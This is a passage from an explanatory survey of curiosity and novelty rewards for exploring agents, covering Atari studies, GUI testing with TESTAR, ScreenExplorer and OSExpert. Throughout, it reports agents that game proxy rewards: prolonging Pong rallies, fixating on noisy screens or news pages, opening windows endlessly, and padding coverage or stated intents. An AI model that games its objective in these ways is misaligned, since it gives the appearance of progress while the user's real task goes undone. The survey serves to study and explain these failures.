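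This is the best evidence that surprise can stand in for success, but it comes from games, where, as the study points out, designers put new sights where a successful player will find them. Ordinary office software isn't designed so that unfamiliar screens lead towards a correct sales report. Even in a few of the games, the curious agent did worse than random play. In Pong it learned to prolong the rallies while its score levelled off. When Burda and colleagues made both players curious, the rallies eventually grew so long that the emulator stopped responding to the players and began cycling through background colours.

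### The noisy television

A prediction can also fail because the outcome is random, and more experience won't help with that. Suppose an agent's reward for each outcome is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to that outcome. Once it has learned that a coin is fair, it still earns 1 bit for every toss, but it earns nothing for a report it can predict perfectly. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*, after the standard example of a television showing white noise. An office computer has many similar sources of randomness, such as a web page that shows a different advertisement each time the agent reloads it.

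Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their games, so they built a three-dimensional maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received one point for reaching it. Agents with only that reward never found the goal in any trial, while agents that also received a surprise bonus typically learned to find it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs still reached the goal consistently after much longer training. The study presents this result as learning curves without final success rates, so it shows that the television caused a long delay, but not that it trapped agents permanently. These agents also received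 a point at the goal, and an agent with only the surprise bonus would not have had that reward to draw it away from the television.

One of the two methods they tested used the image summaries that had protected Pathak's agent from noise. The summaries failed here because they leave out only what the agent doesn't influence, and this agent's own actions changed the channel. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the extra action as a remote control. This failure matters for software agents because their own actions trigger most of the randomness on a desktop, as when an advertisement changes after the agent clicks "reload".

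The problem also arises in environments without an added television. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of rooms for keys and treasure. Researchers often make the game repeat the player's previous action at random, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. An agent with a bonus for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway, it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across, so it kept earning the bonus there. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

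The large-scale study notes that a weak model, a poor learning algorithm or missing information has the same effect as true randomness. Bergman's agent lacked information whenever a small window was hidden behind a large one. If its reward had depended on surprise, the agent could have increased that reward by covering and uncovering windows whose contents its rules could not predict.

### Removing chance from the prediction

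Random network distillation keeps the prediction error but changes what the agent predicts. It uses two neural networks. The first, f, starts with random settings and never changes. It turns each image x into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. The second, f̂, learns from the images the agent has seen to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the remaining error,

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The second network's error is small on familiar images, because it has trained on them, and larger on unfamiliar ones. The agent no longer has to predict the future, and the first network always gives the same output for the same image. Stepping through a doorway therefore produces no lasting surprise once both rooms are familiar, even if the outcome of the step is uncertain.

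In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with this bonus and the game's own score averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The bonus did not help in Pitfall!, another game with very rare rewards, where the agent averaged −3 and people average 6,464. Agents given only the bonus still found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21 of the 24 on the first level. Their scores rose because opening new rooms requires keys, and picking up keys earns points. But the scores were not consistently high, because an agent had no reason to keep picking up a key once doing so was familiar.

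Burda and colleagues also plotted the bonus over one episode. It jumped when the agent first picked up a torch, but also when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, so the bonus does not distinguish a rare achievement from a rare disaster. Once agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or slipping between laser gates, which the researchers call "dancing with skulls". The researchers suggest that such moments were rare in the agents' experience because they are hard to survive. An agent working on a desktop might be drawn to a rarely seen error message in the same way.

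The method also failed to produce long plans. To finish the first level, the player must pass two locked doors at the end. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut. Opening those doors earns an immediate reward, and the bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh it.

The fixed network removes randomness only from the answer that the second network has to predict. If the image is noise, every image is new and the second network never learns to match the fixed one. Much like visit counts, the method therefore depends on how the state is described, as a later experiment with a noisy grid shows.

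### Rewarding progress instead of error

The agent's trouble with the television is that it earns a reward for not knowing something it can never learn. Schmidhuber's answer, which he first put into practice in 1991, is to reward improvement in the agent's model. Let C(m, h) be the number of bits needed to record the history h with the help of a model m, so that a better model gives a smaller number. After the agent has observed something and updated its model, the reward is

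C(old model, h) − C(new model, h).

Schmidhuber illustrates this with a room of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains white noise. Opening a red box improves the agent's model, but opening a blue box does not, however surprising the contents, because one sample of noise does not help to predict the next. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box. Likewise, a television stops producing reward once the agent has learned all it can from it. Anything the agent already understands also produces no reward, so the agent should lose interest both in what is too easy and in what is impossible to learn.

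The formula requires testing both models on the same history. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5, sees heads, and moves to 0.55. Its error on that toss drops from 0.5 to 0.45. But on a history of fifty heads and fifty tails, the new model's error is 0.45 on heads and 0.55 on tails, so its average error is still 0.5 and it has made no progress. If a designer measures improvement only on the latest observation, the agent will keep receiving small rewards for noise.

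Testing on the whole history avoids this, but each test takes more computation as the history grows. If Bergman's agent had rechecked all its earlier clicks after each new one, its 150,000 clicks would have required about 11 billion predictions for each of the two models. Schmidhuber acknowledges that practical systems had used only parts of the history. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they used prediction error because nobody knew of a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

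A method that needs less computation comes from robotics. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner described a robot that sorts its experience into regions and tracks the average error in each. If the average in one region falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the robot has made progress of 0.2 there. In a region full of noise, the average stays at 0.5, so the robot gets no reward for progress. Averages are steadier than single observations, but someone has to decide how the robot divides its experience and how far back it looks. If one region contains both a television and a learnable toy, the average can't separate them. Slow learning is also a problem, because the method can't distinguish a region where the robot has made no progress yet from one where progress is impossible.

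In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several of these rewards on a 30-by-30 grid. Every cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half always shows the same picture, while the pixels in the right half are random on every visit. The agent starts at the border, on the noisy side, and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the error of its final predictions for the learnable half, averaged over five runs. Predicting a value halfway between black and white for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07.

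| Intrinsic reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 |
| Error minus estimated noise (Bhaskara and Wang) | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned nothing useful because it spent nearly all its time among the random pictures. Random network distillation did almost as badly when its input was the picture, but slightly better than random moves when its input was the agent's position. One-step progress, which measures improvement only on the latest observation, did far better than raw error but worse than random moves. Bhaskara and Wang attribute its poor result to the noise in a single sample, which was also the problem in the coin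 example.

Their own reward is the current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain after training. A second network learns this estimate while the agent explores. For a random picture, the two numbers soon match and the reward drops to about zero. The second network's task is easier than the main model's because it only has to learn how hard each cell is to predict. Its estimates for the random cells were close to the true value after about 400 steps. If the researchers had supplied the true noise level, the final error would have been 1.74, so better estimates would have helped little. However, the test was small, and the researchers have not yet tried their method on anything larger. A random walk easily covers a grid without walls, so random moves are a stronger competitor here than they would be in a large building or a complicated program.

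Even if later work solved the measurement problem completely, the agent would still earn a reward for learning anything learnable. It could make real progress by learning exactly where each new window appears, without saving a report. Once it could save a report reliably and predict each step, saving one would earn nothing. Bhaskara and Wang measure success by the accuracy of the agent's model, so learning progress is close to their intended goal, but it is still a proxy when the user wants a report.

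### Keeping options open

*Empowerment* is a measure of control. The large-scale curiosity study describes it as a measurement of how much control an agent has over the state. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who proposed it in 2005, defined it as

max I(A; S′),

where A is the agent's next action or sequence of actions and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the action tells an observer about the result. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. In a predictable environment this comes to log₂ of the number of different states the agent can bring about. An agent locked in a bare cell scores low, and one standing at a junction with all doors open scores high.

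Random outcomes add little because the agent's choice hardly affects them, so a remote control that picks a channel at random adds almost nothing. One with a hundred numbered buttons, each showing a different fixed picture, would add as much as 6.6 bits, even though changing the picture achieves nothing.

An agent rewarded for empowerment would also gain from opening windows. Suppose one click can bring any open window to the front. With one window open, a click has only one possible result, so empowerment is zero. With sixty open, it has sixty possible results, and empowerment is about 5.9 bits. Saving a report closes its document, which removes an option. The agent would therefore have a reason to fill the screen with windows and avoid finishing anything. The agent that earned points for screen changes would produce the same desktop for a different reason.

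Empowerment also does not fade with familiarity, whereas a count bonus does. A junction is as useful on the thousandth visit as on the first. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an intrinsic reward that persists may bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. A designer can reduce the intrinsic reward's weight β over time, but only if there is also a task reward for the agent to learn from.

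### Searching without an objective

All these difficulties might suggest that the agent needs a better-defined objective. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued the opposite in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). An objective can mislead a search, they pointed out, because the steps that lead to a distant goal often don't resemble it. Their alternative, *novelty search*, breeds programs over many generations and keeps those that behave differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a program x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours so far,

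(1/k) × [d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, x_k)],

where d measures how much two behaviours differ.

Their best-known experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. Programs survived in one set of runs if they brought the robot close to the goal, and in the other if the robot finished somewhere new. The harder maze had dead ends that came near the goal with a wall in between, so a robot that got closer to the goal was often on the wrong path. Selecting for closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39 of 40.

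The result is a strong argument against using distance to the goal as a reward in such a maze, but a weaker one for doing without criteria, because Lehman and Stanley still had to choose what counts as a difference. They compared the robots' final positions, so two robots that finished in the same corner counted as the same, however differently they had moved. In a closed maze, the search soon uses up the dead ends, and the only new places left are further along. When they opened part of the outer wall, novelty search rarely found the goal, because a robot could always finish at another new spot outside. The desktop agent has the same problem when it can keep opening new windows.

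On a computer, the designer would have to decide whether an extra window makes two final screens different, or whether an extra space makes two files different. Somebody also has to recognise the solution. In the maze experiments, the experimenters checked whether a robot had reached the goal, and that check did not use novelty. This suggests a more modest use for novelty search, which is to produce varied candidates for a separate test. Jin and colleagues similarly separate exploration from evaluation, since their agent explores first and receives its reward function afterwards.

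### Novelty in language models

Since 2025 researchers have adapted intrinsic rewards to language models. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. They first tried visit counts, turning each written solution into a list of numbers and sorting the lists into cells so that similar solutions would be counted together. Most solutions landed in or next to the same few cells even though their reasoning differed, so the counts were of little use. Too few solutions counted as new, the opposite of the problem with the desktop agent's first description.

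They replaced the counts with a bonus for text that the model itself finds unlikely,

B = −(1/T) × [log p₁ + … + log p_T],

where T is the number of word fragments in the solution and p_t is the probability the model gave to the one it chose at position t. The trivial outcome is easy to see, since nonsense is unlikely text. Dai and colleagues warn of this themselves, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, makes the same objection to scores of this type: a model can raise its novelty by writing incoherently. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reports a related concern, and adds a penalty so that a few extremely improbable fragments can't dominate the reward.

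*CDE* caps the novelty bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the reward for the answer. If that fraction is one half, for example, a correct answer worth 1 point can earn at most 1.5, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise no higher than −0.5. A novel wrong answer therefore always scores below a familiar correct one. The weight of the bonus also decreases during training. Models trained this way gained about three points on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. This modest gain depends on the program that checks the answers, since novelty affects only how strongly each correct solution is encouraged and each wrong one punished.

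The overview also describes INTUITOR, which trains a model using only its own certainty as the reward. Another group of researchers does the opposite and rewards a model for being unsure of its words. Both signals may help a model that already answers many questions correctly, but they can't both measure how good an answer is.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) objects to the whole approach of giving a bonus for unusual text, arguing that the bonus concerns the model's own output and not the environment. An agent could describe a spreadsheet in ever more surprising words without learning what any of its buttons do. The paper proposes reserving the word "curiosity" for agents that predict how the environment will respond, improve those predictions during the task, choose actions to improve them and retain what they have learned. It is a position paper and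 does not test whether agents that meet this standard do better.

The few systems that come close to the standard have again run into the problem of measuring learning progress. Amayuelas and colleagues report that WorldLLM, a 2025 system that writes and revises hypotheses about its environment, worked best when rewarded for prediction error. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate. They also cite a 2026 study that trained a policy to maximise the learning progress of a language model with fixed weights, which learned only from the text in its context. This worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment, but an agent that operates software changes its environment with almost every click.

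An agent can make use of its uncertainty without being rewarded for it. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps looks up outside information when it is unsure about an app it has not used before, and stores what it finds on a card for later use. The agent earns no points for being unsure, so it has no incentive to seek out a noisy screen. It still needs the user or some other test to establish whether it has done the task.

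## What happened when agents were rewarded for exploring real software?

Software testers have long used agents that click at random. These agents succeed when the program crashes or freezes, a criterion that most exploring agents lack. Developers want to know about these failures however the agent reached them.

Bauersfeld and Vos describe an agent of this kind in *User interface level testing with TESTAR*. TESTAR uses the operating system's accessibility interface, which supports tools for people with disabilities, to find the buttons, menus and text boxes on the screen. It lists the possible actions, leaving out buttons that are disabled or covered by a message box, then performs one at random and repeats. In an earlier trial on Microsoft Word, 48 hours of this process produced 14 sequences of actions that ended in a crash.

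In the later experiments, a program counted as crashed if it closed unexpectedly or did not respond for more than 60 seconds. The closure had to be unexpected because choosing "Quit" also closes a program. The 60-second rule could mistake ordinary heavy processing for a crash. For example, iTunes can be unresponsive for a while when it imports music, so an agent trained on that rule alone could have learned to import large music libraries. Bauersfeld and Vos examined video recordings of each crash to rule out such cases.

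The number of crashes is also only a proxy for the number of faults. In one experiment TESTAR crashed the programs 33 times, and 21 of those crashes happened again when the researchers replayed the same actions. Without the source code, they couldn't tell how many different faults had caused the crashes. An agent rewarded for each crash might do best by finding one fault and triggering it repeatedly. Counting crashes also misses faults that don't crash the program, such as a wrong total in a sales report.

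### Preferring actions the agent has not tried

Random clicking rarely reaches deeply nested dialogs, so Bauersfeld and Vos added an intrinsic reward to TESTAR. An action it has already taken x times earns 1/x, and one it has never taken earns a large fixed amount. The reward resembles the steeper of the two visit bonuses, but it depends on action counts instead of state counts.

Always choosing the least-used action on the screen would not be enough, because the agent may have to repeat a familiar action to reach an unfamiliar one. Bauersfeld and Vos therefore used *Q-learning*, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, including what it makes possible later. After every action, TESTAR sets the estimate to

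reward + γ × (highest estimate among the actions now available),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an untried action is worth 100. Opening a menu that the agent has opened ten times earns only 0.1, but if the menu contains an untried command, the estimate is 0.1 + 50 = 50.1. The agent therefore opens the menu again.

The reward depends on recognising whether the agent has taken an action before. Bauersfeld and Vos point out that opening a document in a text editor changes the title of the editor's main window. If TESTAR identified buttons partly by that title, every button would count as untried after each new document, and the agent would have a reason to keep opening documents. They chose more stable properties, such as a window's help text.

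Researchers compared three versions of TESTAR on nine Macintosh applications, with three runs for each. The default version chose at random among all visible, unblocked actions. The other two chose from a set of sensible actions that the researchers had specified for each application, usually in about 30 lines of code. One of these chose at random and the other used Q-learning.

| Version | Average time to a crash |
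|---|---|
| Random choice among all available actions | 720 minutes |
| Random choice among specified actions | 81 minutes |
| Q-learning among specified actions | 82 minutes |

The version with Q-learning took about 2.5 times as many different actions as the random version with the same choices, but it did not crash the programs significantly faster. It was quicker on six applications and slower on three. With so few runs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage, but the wider exploration clearly didn't bring a matching increase in speed. The large improvement came from the specified actions, in other words from a person's judgement of what was worth trying. (The default version's true average would be even higher, because the researchers stopped any run that had not produced a crash within 24 hours.)

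Bauersfeld and Vos left the cause to future work. Perhaps some crashes require repeating the same action many times, or combining familiar actions in an unusual way, and the reward encourages neither.

### Rewarding a particular function

Testers often want to check a specific function before releasing a new version of a program. In *DRIFT*, Harries, Storan-Clarke and colleagues (2020) trained agents to do this in Windows 10. A programmer marks a function, such as adding a Bluetooth device, and the software writes a log entry whenever that function runs. The agent's reward is the number of these entries. The agent could have kept earning reward by pressing the same button repeatedly, but the researchers reset the system after each success.

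Their three tasks each took two clicks by the shortest route. The trained agent found that route every time, while random agents had needed between 443 and 852 steps on average, depending on the task. This comparison overstates what training achieved, because the agent learned each task from 20 recorded episodes in which random agents had already found the function by clicking. The episodes were not recorded with a particular task in mind, so this is close to the scheme in which an agent explores first and receives its reward function later.

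Harries and colleagues also tested a version that sometimes chose actions with lower estimates. The more random its choices were, the more distinct pages it visited and the less efficiently it did its task. This is to be expected, because a reward for opening the notification settings gives the agent no reason to look at anything else.

The log is a more specific criterion than a count of new screens, but it records only that a function ran. An agent can get the reward for "Add Bluetooth or other device" without connecting a device. That may be enough for a tester checking whether the button can be reached, but not for a user who wants to connect headphones.

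### Why coverage is weaker evidence than a fault

When an agent finds no crash, testers often judge it by *coverage*, the proportion of the program's code or interface that it has exercised. Coverage is useful because an agent can't trigger a fault in a dialog it never opens, but opening the dialog is easier than finding the fault.

Suppose a program calculates the average value of a sale by dividing the month's total by the number of sales, and fails if there were none. An agent that presses every button using figures from a month with sales will cover the whole interface and run the faulty line without triggering the failure. Another agent may cover much less but find the fault because it happens to start with a month that had no sales. If agents are rewarded for coverage, the first gets the higher reward. An agent could also raise its interface coverage by opening each dialog and immediately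 cancelling it.

Rodríguez Valdés (2025), in *Testing without Scripts*, studied this gap with companies that used TESTAR. Besides ordinary code coverage, she considered "code smells", patterns in source code that suggest deeper problems of structure or maintenance. Higher code coverage meant broader exploration, but the tests did not necessarily reach more of the code with these smells. An agent can therefore look thorough by one reasonable measure and not by another. This doesn't show that broad tests miss bugs, because a code smell is not itself a fault. She also examined rewards as a way to balance random choice with more targeted exploration, and that balance depends on which measure the tester wants to improve.

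### ScreenExplorer: a model trained to change the screen

In *ScreenExplorer*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a *computer-use agent*, which operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Its only task was to explore as much as possible in a limited number of steps. The agent was a version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text as input. With 3 billion adjustable parameters, it was small for a model of this kind. It received a screenshot of a Linux desktop and replied with a sentence stating its intent and an action, such as a double click at certain coordinates.

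The reward for each action was

F × (C + D + W + I).

F is 1 if the reply has the correct format and 0 if it does not. A badly formatted action therefore earns nothing, and the computer does not carry it out. The other terms reward the following:

- C, immediate change: how much the screen differs before and after the action.
- D, later diversity: how much the screens before the action differ, on average, from those that come after it in the same episode.
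- W, surprise: how much the new screen differs from the one predicted by a *world model*, a second network that learns during training to predict the result of each action.
- I, intent: how closely the stated intent matches the text on the screen and the label at the point where the agent clicks.

The researchers calculated C, D and W separately for the screen's image and its text. They converted each image and each text into a list of numbers and measured the difference between two lists as 1 minus their cosine similarity, so identical screens differ by 0.

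C is close to the criterion that led the desktop agent to open sixty windows, and the other terms don't measure usefulness either. The intent term compares only words, so an agent can earn points by clicking on a headline and naming it in its statement of intent, even if nothing opens. In the experiment, the diversity rewards levelled off after about 100 rounds of training, and the model then increased its reward by improving its statements of intent.

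In each round, the agent took ten actions on each of eight copies of the desktop. Training then made an action more likely if its reward was above the average for that round. Two hundred rounds took about 26 hours on one graphics processor. At first the model often clicked in nearly random places, and in one example it copied the click coordinates from its instructions. By round 50 it could launch applications, and by round 100 it was opening news articles and looking through the office suite LibreOffice.

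Niu and colleagues then ran each model for 20 episodes of ten steps, which gave 200 screens per model. They measured the average difference between pairs of screens, in image and in text, both within episodes and across all 200. The average diversity is the mean of these four numbers. The table shows results at a temperature of 1.0, the higher of two settings for the randomness of the model's output.

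| Model | Correctly formatted actions | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original 3-billion-parameter model | 62% | 0.21 |
| After training with the reward | 99% | 0.51 |
| After distillation | 93% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, untrained for this purpose | 96% | 0.43 |

Part of the gain in diversity from 0.21 to 0.51 reflects basic competence, because a badly formatted action leaves the screen unchanged. But formatting can't account for all of it, since at the lower temperature of 0.5 the original model formatted 84 per cent of its actions correctly and still had a diversity of only 0.17. The trained model had also learned to hit the icons it aimed at.

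The researchers repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. Without the world model, the agent struggled even to learn the correct format, and its exploration stagnated early. With surprise as the only exploration reward, the agent got past this stage but explored less well than with the full reward. Without the reward for immediate change, the agent often got stuck in ineffective attempts. In one case it learned to open the browser but explored little further.

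According to Niu and colleagues, the surprise term helped at the start because it spread out the rewards. The training method learns from differences between the rewards in a round, so it has little to go on when nearly every early action fails and earns about the same. Spreading the rewards out made it easier to find a direction for improvement. On this account, the early benefit had little to do with whether surprising screens are worth seeing.

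### Stuck on the news

Agents also got stuck clicking the first news item or opening video sites. Niu and colleagues identify this as the noisy-TV problem, here in an agent connected to the live web. Their reward made the behaviour especially attractive because all four terms in the brackets favour it. A new article changes the screen, differs from earlier pages and is hard to predict, and its headline gives the agent suitable words for its statement of intent.

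The world model's prediction error fell slightly at the start of training and then fluctuated at a high level. Niu and colleagues interpret this as sustained curiosity that drives further exploration. But the error would follow the same pattern if the agent kept viewing news and videos that the model could never learn to predict, so the high error doesn't show whether the agent was exploring well or stuck on such content.

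Long training can also make a model repeat responses that earned high rewards early on. To counter this, Niu and colleagues used *distillation*, training a fresh copy of the original model on good steps selected from the training records. People choosing the examples required each action to accomplish its stated intent, which an automatic filter did not check. The researchers consider the examples chosen by people better, but the diversity score doesn't reflect this, since the two resulting models had nearly the same average, 0.53 and 0.55.

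A more basic weakness is that the score uses the same measure of difference as the reward, applied to the same kinds of image and text summaries. The later-diversity term rewards an action for making later screens differ from earlier ones, and the test averages such differences over all pairs of screens. A high score is good evidence that training achieved what it optimised, but it can't show that the agent found anything useful. An agent that opens a different news article at every step would score well, while one that spends ten steps correcting figures in the same spreadsheet would score badly because the screen hardly changes.

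### Counting functions instead of changes

*Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that is harder to raise with changing content. Its benchmark, UIExplore-Bench, uses a private copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store and manage code. An agent gets 2,000 actions, and its score is the number of distinct interface functions it has observed. For example, all links to repositories count as the single function "view repository", so another repository adds to the score only if its page offers a new function.

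This is the same kind of judgement as leaving the number of open windows out of a state description. The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the average for three people who explored GitLab for an hour.

The test has three levels: abundant, where GitLab is full of repositories; moderate, where it has none; and sparse, where it has no repositories or users and the agent starts logged out. The agent can read the web page's underlying code in structured mode but sees only an image in screen mode. The table gives percentages of the human average after 2,000 actions.

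| Agent | Abundant | Moderate | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, structured mode | 44.1 | 17.4 | 3.7 |
| Following links breadth-first, structured mode | 89.5 | 30.5 | 5.8 |
| UIExplore-AlGo, structured mode | 80.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Random, screen mode | 37.6 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| UIExplore-AlGo, screen mode | 59.3 | 60.1 | 57.6 |

UIExplore-AlGo, the researchers' own agent, uses a language model to describe each page and suggest larger actions, such as "create project". The agent ranks these by novelty and by how likely they are to open up new functions. This had no advantage over following links on a site full of content, but it made a very large difference on an empty site. There, many functions appear only after the agent has registered a user and created a project, a sequence that random clicking rarely completes.

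A reward for novelty can also make it harder for an agent to finish a task. When Nica and colleagues repeated one test with three random seeds, one run did no better than simple baselines. In that run, the agent failed to create a project on its first attempts, and its preference for novelty then made it less likely to try again. The main results in the table come from single runs, so moderate differences between agents may be due to chance.

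The score counts a function as soon as it is available to the agent, whether or not the agent uses it. A second measure, available only in structured mode, gives the number of distinct functions the agent acted on as a percentage of its steps. At the abundant level, UIExplore-AlGo reached 34.2 per cent and random clicking 8.8 per cent. Neither measure shows whether an agent could use what it had found to do a job. Nica and colleagues leave that to future work and say they will release their exploration data to support it.

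### Did exploration help with later tasks?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *OSExpert*. Their agent searches an application for *unit functions*, single operations such as making text bold. It follows one branch of the menus to the end before going back to try another. At each step, it restarts the application, repeats the clicks that led to the current point and tries something new.

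A model then compares the before and after screenshots. If a menu has opened, the agent adds its contents to the list of things to explore. If the agent has completed a function, it saves the plan and the clicks as a skill. If something has gone wrong, it retries a limited number of times and then records the failure. An effect on the screen is not enough to count as a discovered function. For example, the model's instructions classify clicking "Bold" with no text selected as a badly posed exploration step. Finally, the agent proposes longer tasks that combine several functions and adds these to its skills.

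Liu and colleagues wrote 113 test tasks. The table compares Qwen-3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with and without the system built on its own exploration. MiniWord is a text editor that the researchers designed with an unfamiliar layout. The precise tasks require actions such as selecting exact text or tracing the outline of an object.

| Tasks | Number | Success without exploration | Success with exploration |
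|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, GIMP (image editor) | 6 | 0% | 33% |
| Long tasks, LibreOffice | 24 | 0% | 29% |
| Tableau (charts) | 20 | 0% | 25% |
| MiniWord | 30 | 0% | 37% |
| Precise tasks, GIMP | 14 | 7% | 28% |
| Precise tasks, LibreOffice | 19 | 10% | 26% |

These percentages correspond to about 34 tasks out of 113 with exploration and three without. No other system tested exceeded 10 per cent in any category. The improvement on precise tasks came mainly from action templates that the researchers supplied, such as a procedure for tracing an outline with an image-segmentation tool. Without the templates, the success rates on those tasks were 14 and 10 per cent. Removing the templates did not change the results on the long tasks, so the skills learned by exploring seem to have helped there.

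The improvement in speed is harder to interpret. With its skills, the agent took an average of 28 to 41 seconds per task, depending on the category, compared with 83 to 153 seconds for the model alone. But the average includes failed attempts, and most of the saving came from giving up early when a request matched a function that the agent had failed to perform during exploration. Without early stopping, the average was 61 to 91 seconds. Stopping early is sensible if the agent can't do the task, but it lowers the average time even when the agent could have succeeded.

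Liu and colleagues did not vary how much of an application the agent explored, so these results do not show that wider exploration improves performance. The agent explored all of MiniWord, but in GIMP and LibreOffice the researchers limited it to the parts most relevant to the later tasks, such as GIMP's "Image" and "Colors" menus. Even so, it visited 721 states in GIMP, and exploring an application with GPT-5 as planner cost around 20 to 50 dollars. Exploring with GPT-5 and a specialised model instead of the 8-billion-parameter model raised the success rate on long LibreOffice tasks from 29 to 31 per cent and left the other categories unchanged.

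The benefit was also much smaller on OSWorld, an established benchmark for computer-use agents with mostly shorter tasks. Success rates rose by two to four percentage points in GIMP and in LibreOffice's word processor and presentation program, but did not rise in its spreadsheet program. Liu and colleagues explain that exploration mainly kept errors from accumulating over many steps. With only a few retries per function, the models rarely learned to do anything they could not already do.

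## Can an agent choose its own goals and tell which are worth reaching?

An agent that sets its own goals has to judge both whether it reached each goal and whether the goal was worth reaching. The desktop agent can check whether it reached the goal "open twelve windows" by counting the windows, but it can't learn from the count whether anyone wants twelve windows open.

A goal here means a description paired with a test. The description, such as "a saved report", specifies what the agent should aim for. The test is a success criterion for that goal alone, and it may apply to one state or to a record of several. Bergman supplied both for her overlapping windows. An agent that sets its own goals must get them from its own experience, a second program or a language model.

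Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, studied agents of this kind, which researchers call *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Their agent acted in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a household simulation that consists entirely of text, and they wanted it to learn to freeze and boil water. At each step the agent reads a description of the room and picks one of about 800 permitted actions. A goal is a phrase from such a description, for example "a substance called water". The test checks whether the phrase appears word for word when the agent looks around. The agent repeats four steps:

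1. Propose: it draws a goal from the list of goals it has met so far.
2. Attempt: it takes up to 30 actions aimed at that goal.
3. Check: it searches the room description for the phrase.
4. Learn: it stores the attempt with its result and adjusts its policy, which takes the goal as an input along with the state.

"The agent" is also a valid goal in this scheme. The phrase occurs in every room description, so the agent reaches this goal whatever it does. This makes the goal worthless, even though the test for success is always correct.

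### Treating whatever happened as the goal

An untrained agent will fail at most of its goals and learn little from the failures. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed hindsight experience replay as a remedy. After an attempt, the algorithm stores it a second time, with what the agent actually achieved recorded as the goal. Researchers call this *hindsight relabelling*.

On the desktop, an agent that clicks at random rarely finishes a report in a 60-click episode, but it completes at least one of the six steps in about 95 per cent of episodes. If an episode stops after the third step, relabelling counts it as a success at the goal "a report with three steps done". The policy learns which clicks lead to that point, and later attempts can start from there, with only three steps left.

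The same rule has a drawback. If one click in 20 opens a window, a random walk of 240 clicks ends, on average, with twelve open windows. Relabelling turns such a walk into a success at "open twelve windows", and the agent trains on it exactly as it would on a saved report. No walk can fail, because whatever state it ends in becomes its goal. Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) object in *Learning with AMIGo* that the method keeps rewarding the agent for easily reached states even late in training, and gives it no explicit reason to go beyond them.

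Teodorescu and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They wrote a program to act as a *social peer*, which watches an episode and then names what the agent achieved. In the main version, the peer named only 14 goals related to freezing and boiling water, such as an open freezer or a running sink. In another version, it named everything that had come true. Nearly every action in the kitchen changes some description, so the agent in that version collected about 50,000 goals, many of which described containers nested inside one another.

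The table gives average scores over ten runs. The hard goals are those for which the agent must first obtain water.

| How the agent got its goals and feedback | All 14 goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 4.2 | 0 |
| Peer names every achievement | 0 | 0 |
| Peer names relevant achievements | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| The same, with 100 impossible goals added | 67.7 | 42.0 |
| Peer names relevant achievements; agent explores further after each attempt | 77.8 | 55.5 |
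| The same, with goals of intermediate difficulty preferred | 87.3 | 76.4 |

Without relabelling, the agent hardly ever saw a reward. An agent taking 800,000 random actions found water 473 times and never reached a hard goal. An agent that relabelled everything did no better. To learn from memory, it picked a goal and then replayed an attempt that reached it. With 14 relevant goals among 50,000, it picked a relevant one at most about once in 3,600 times. The researchers stopped these runs halfway, and the score covers only the 14 goals, so the agent may have become good at others, such as nesting containers.

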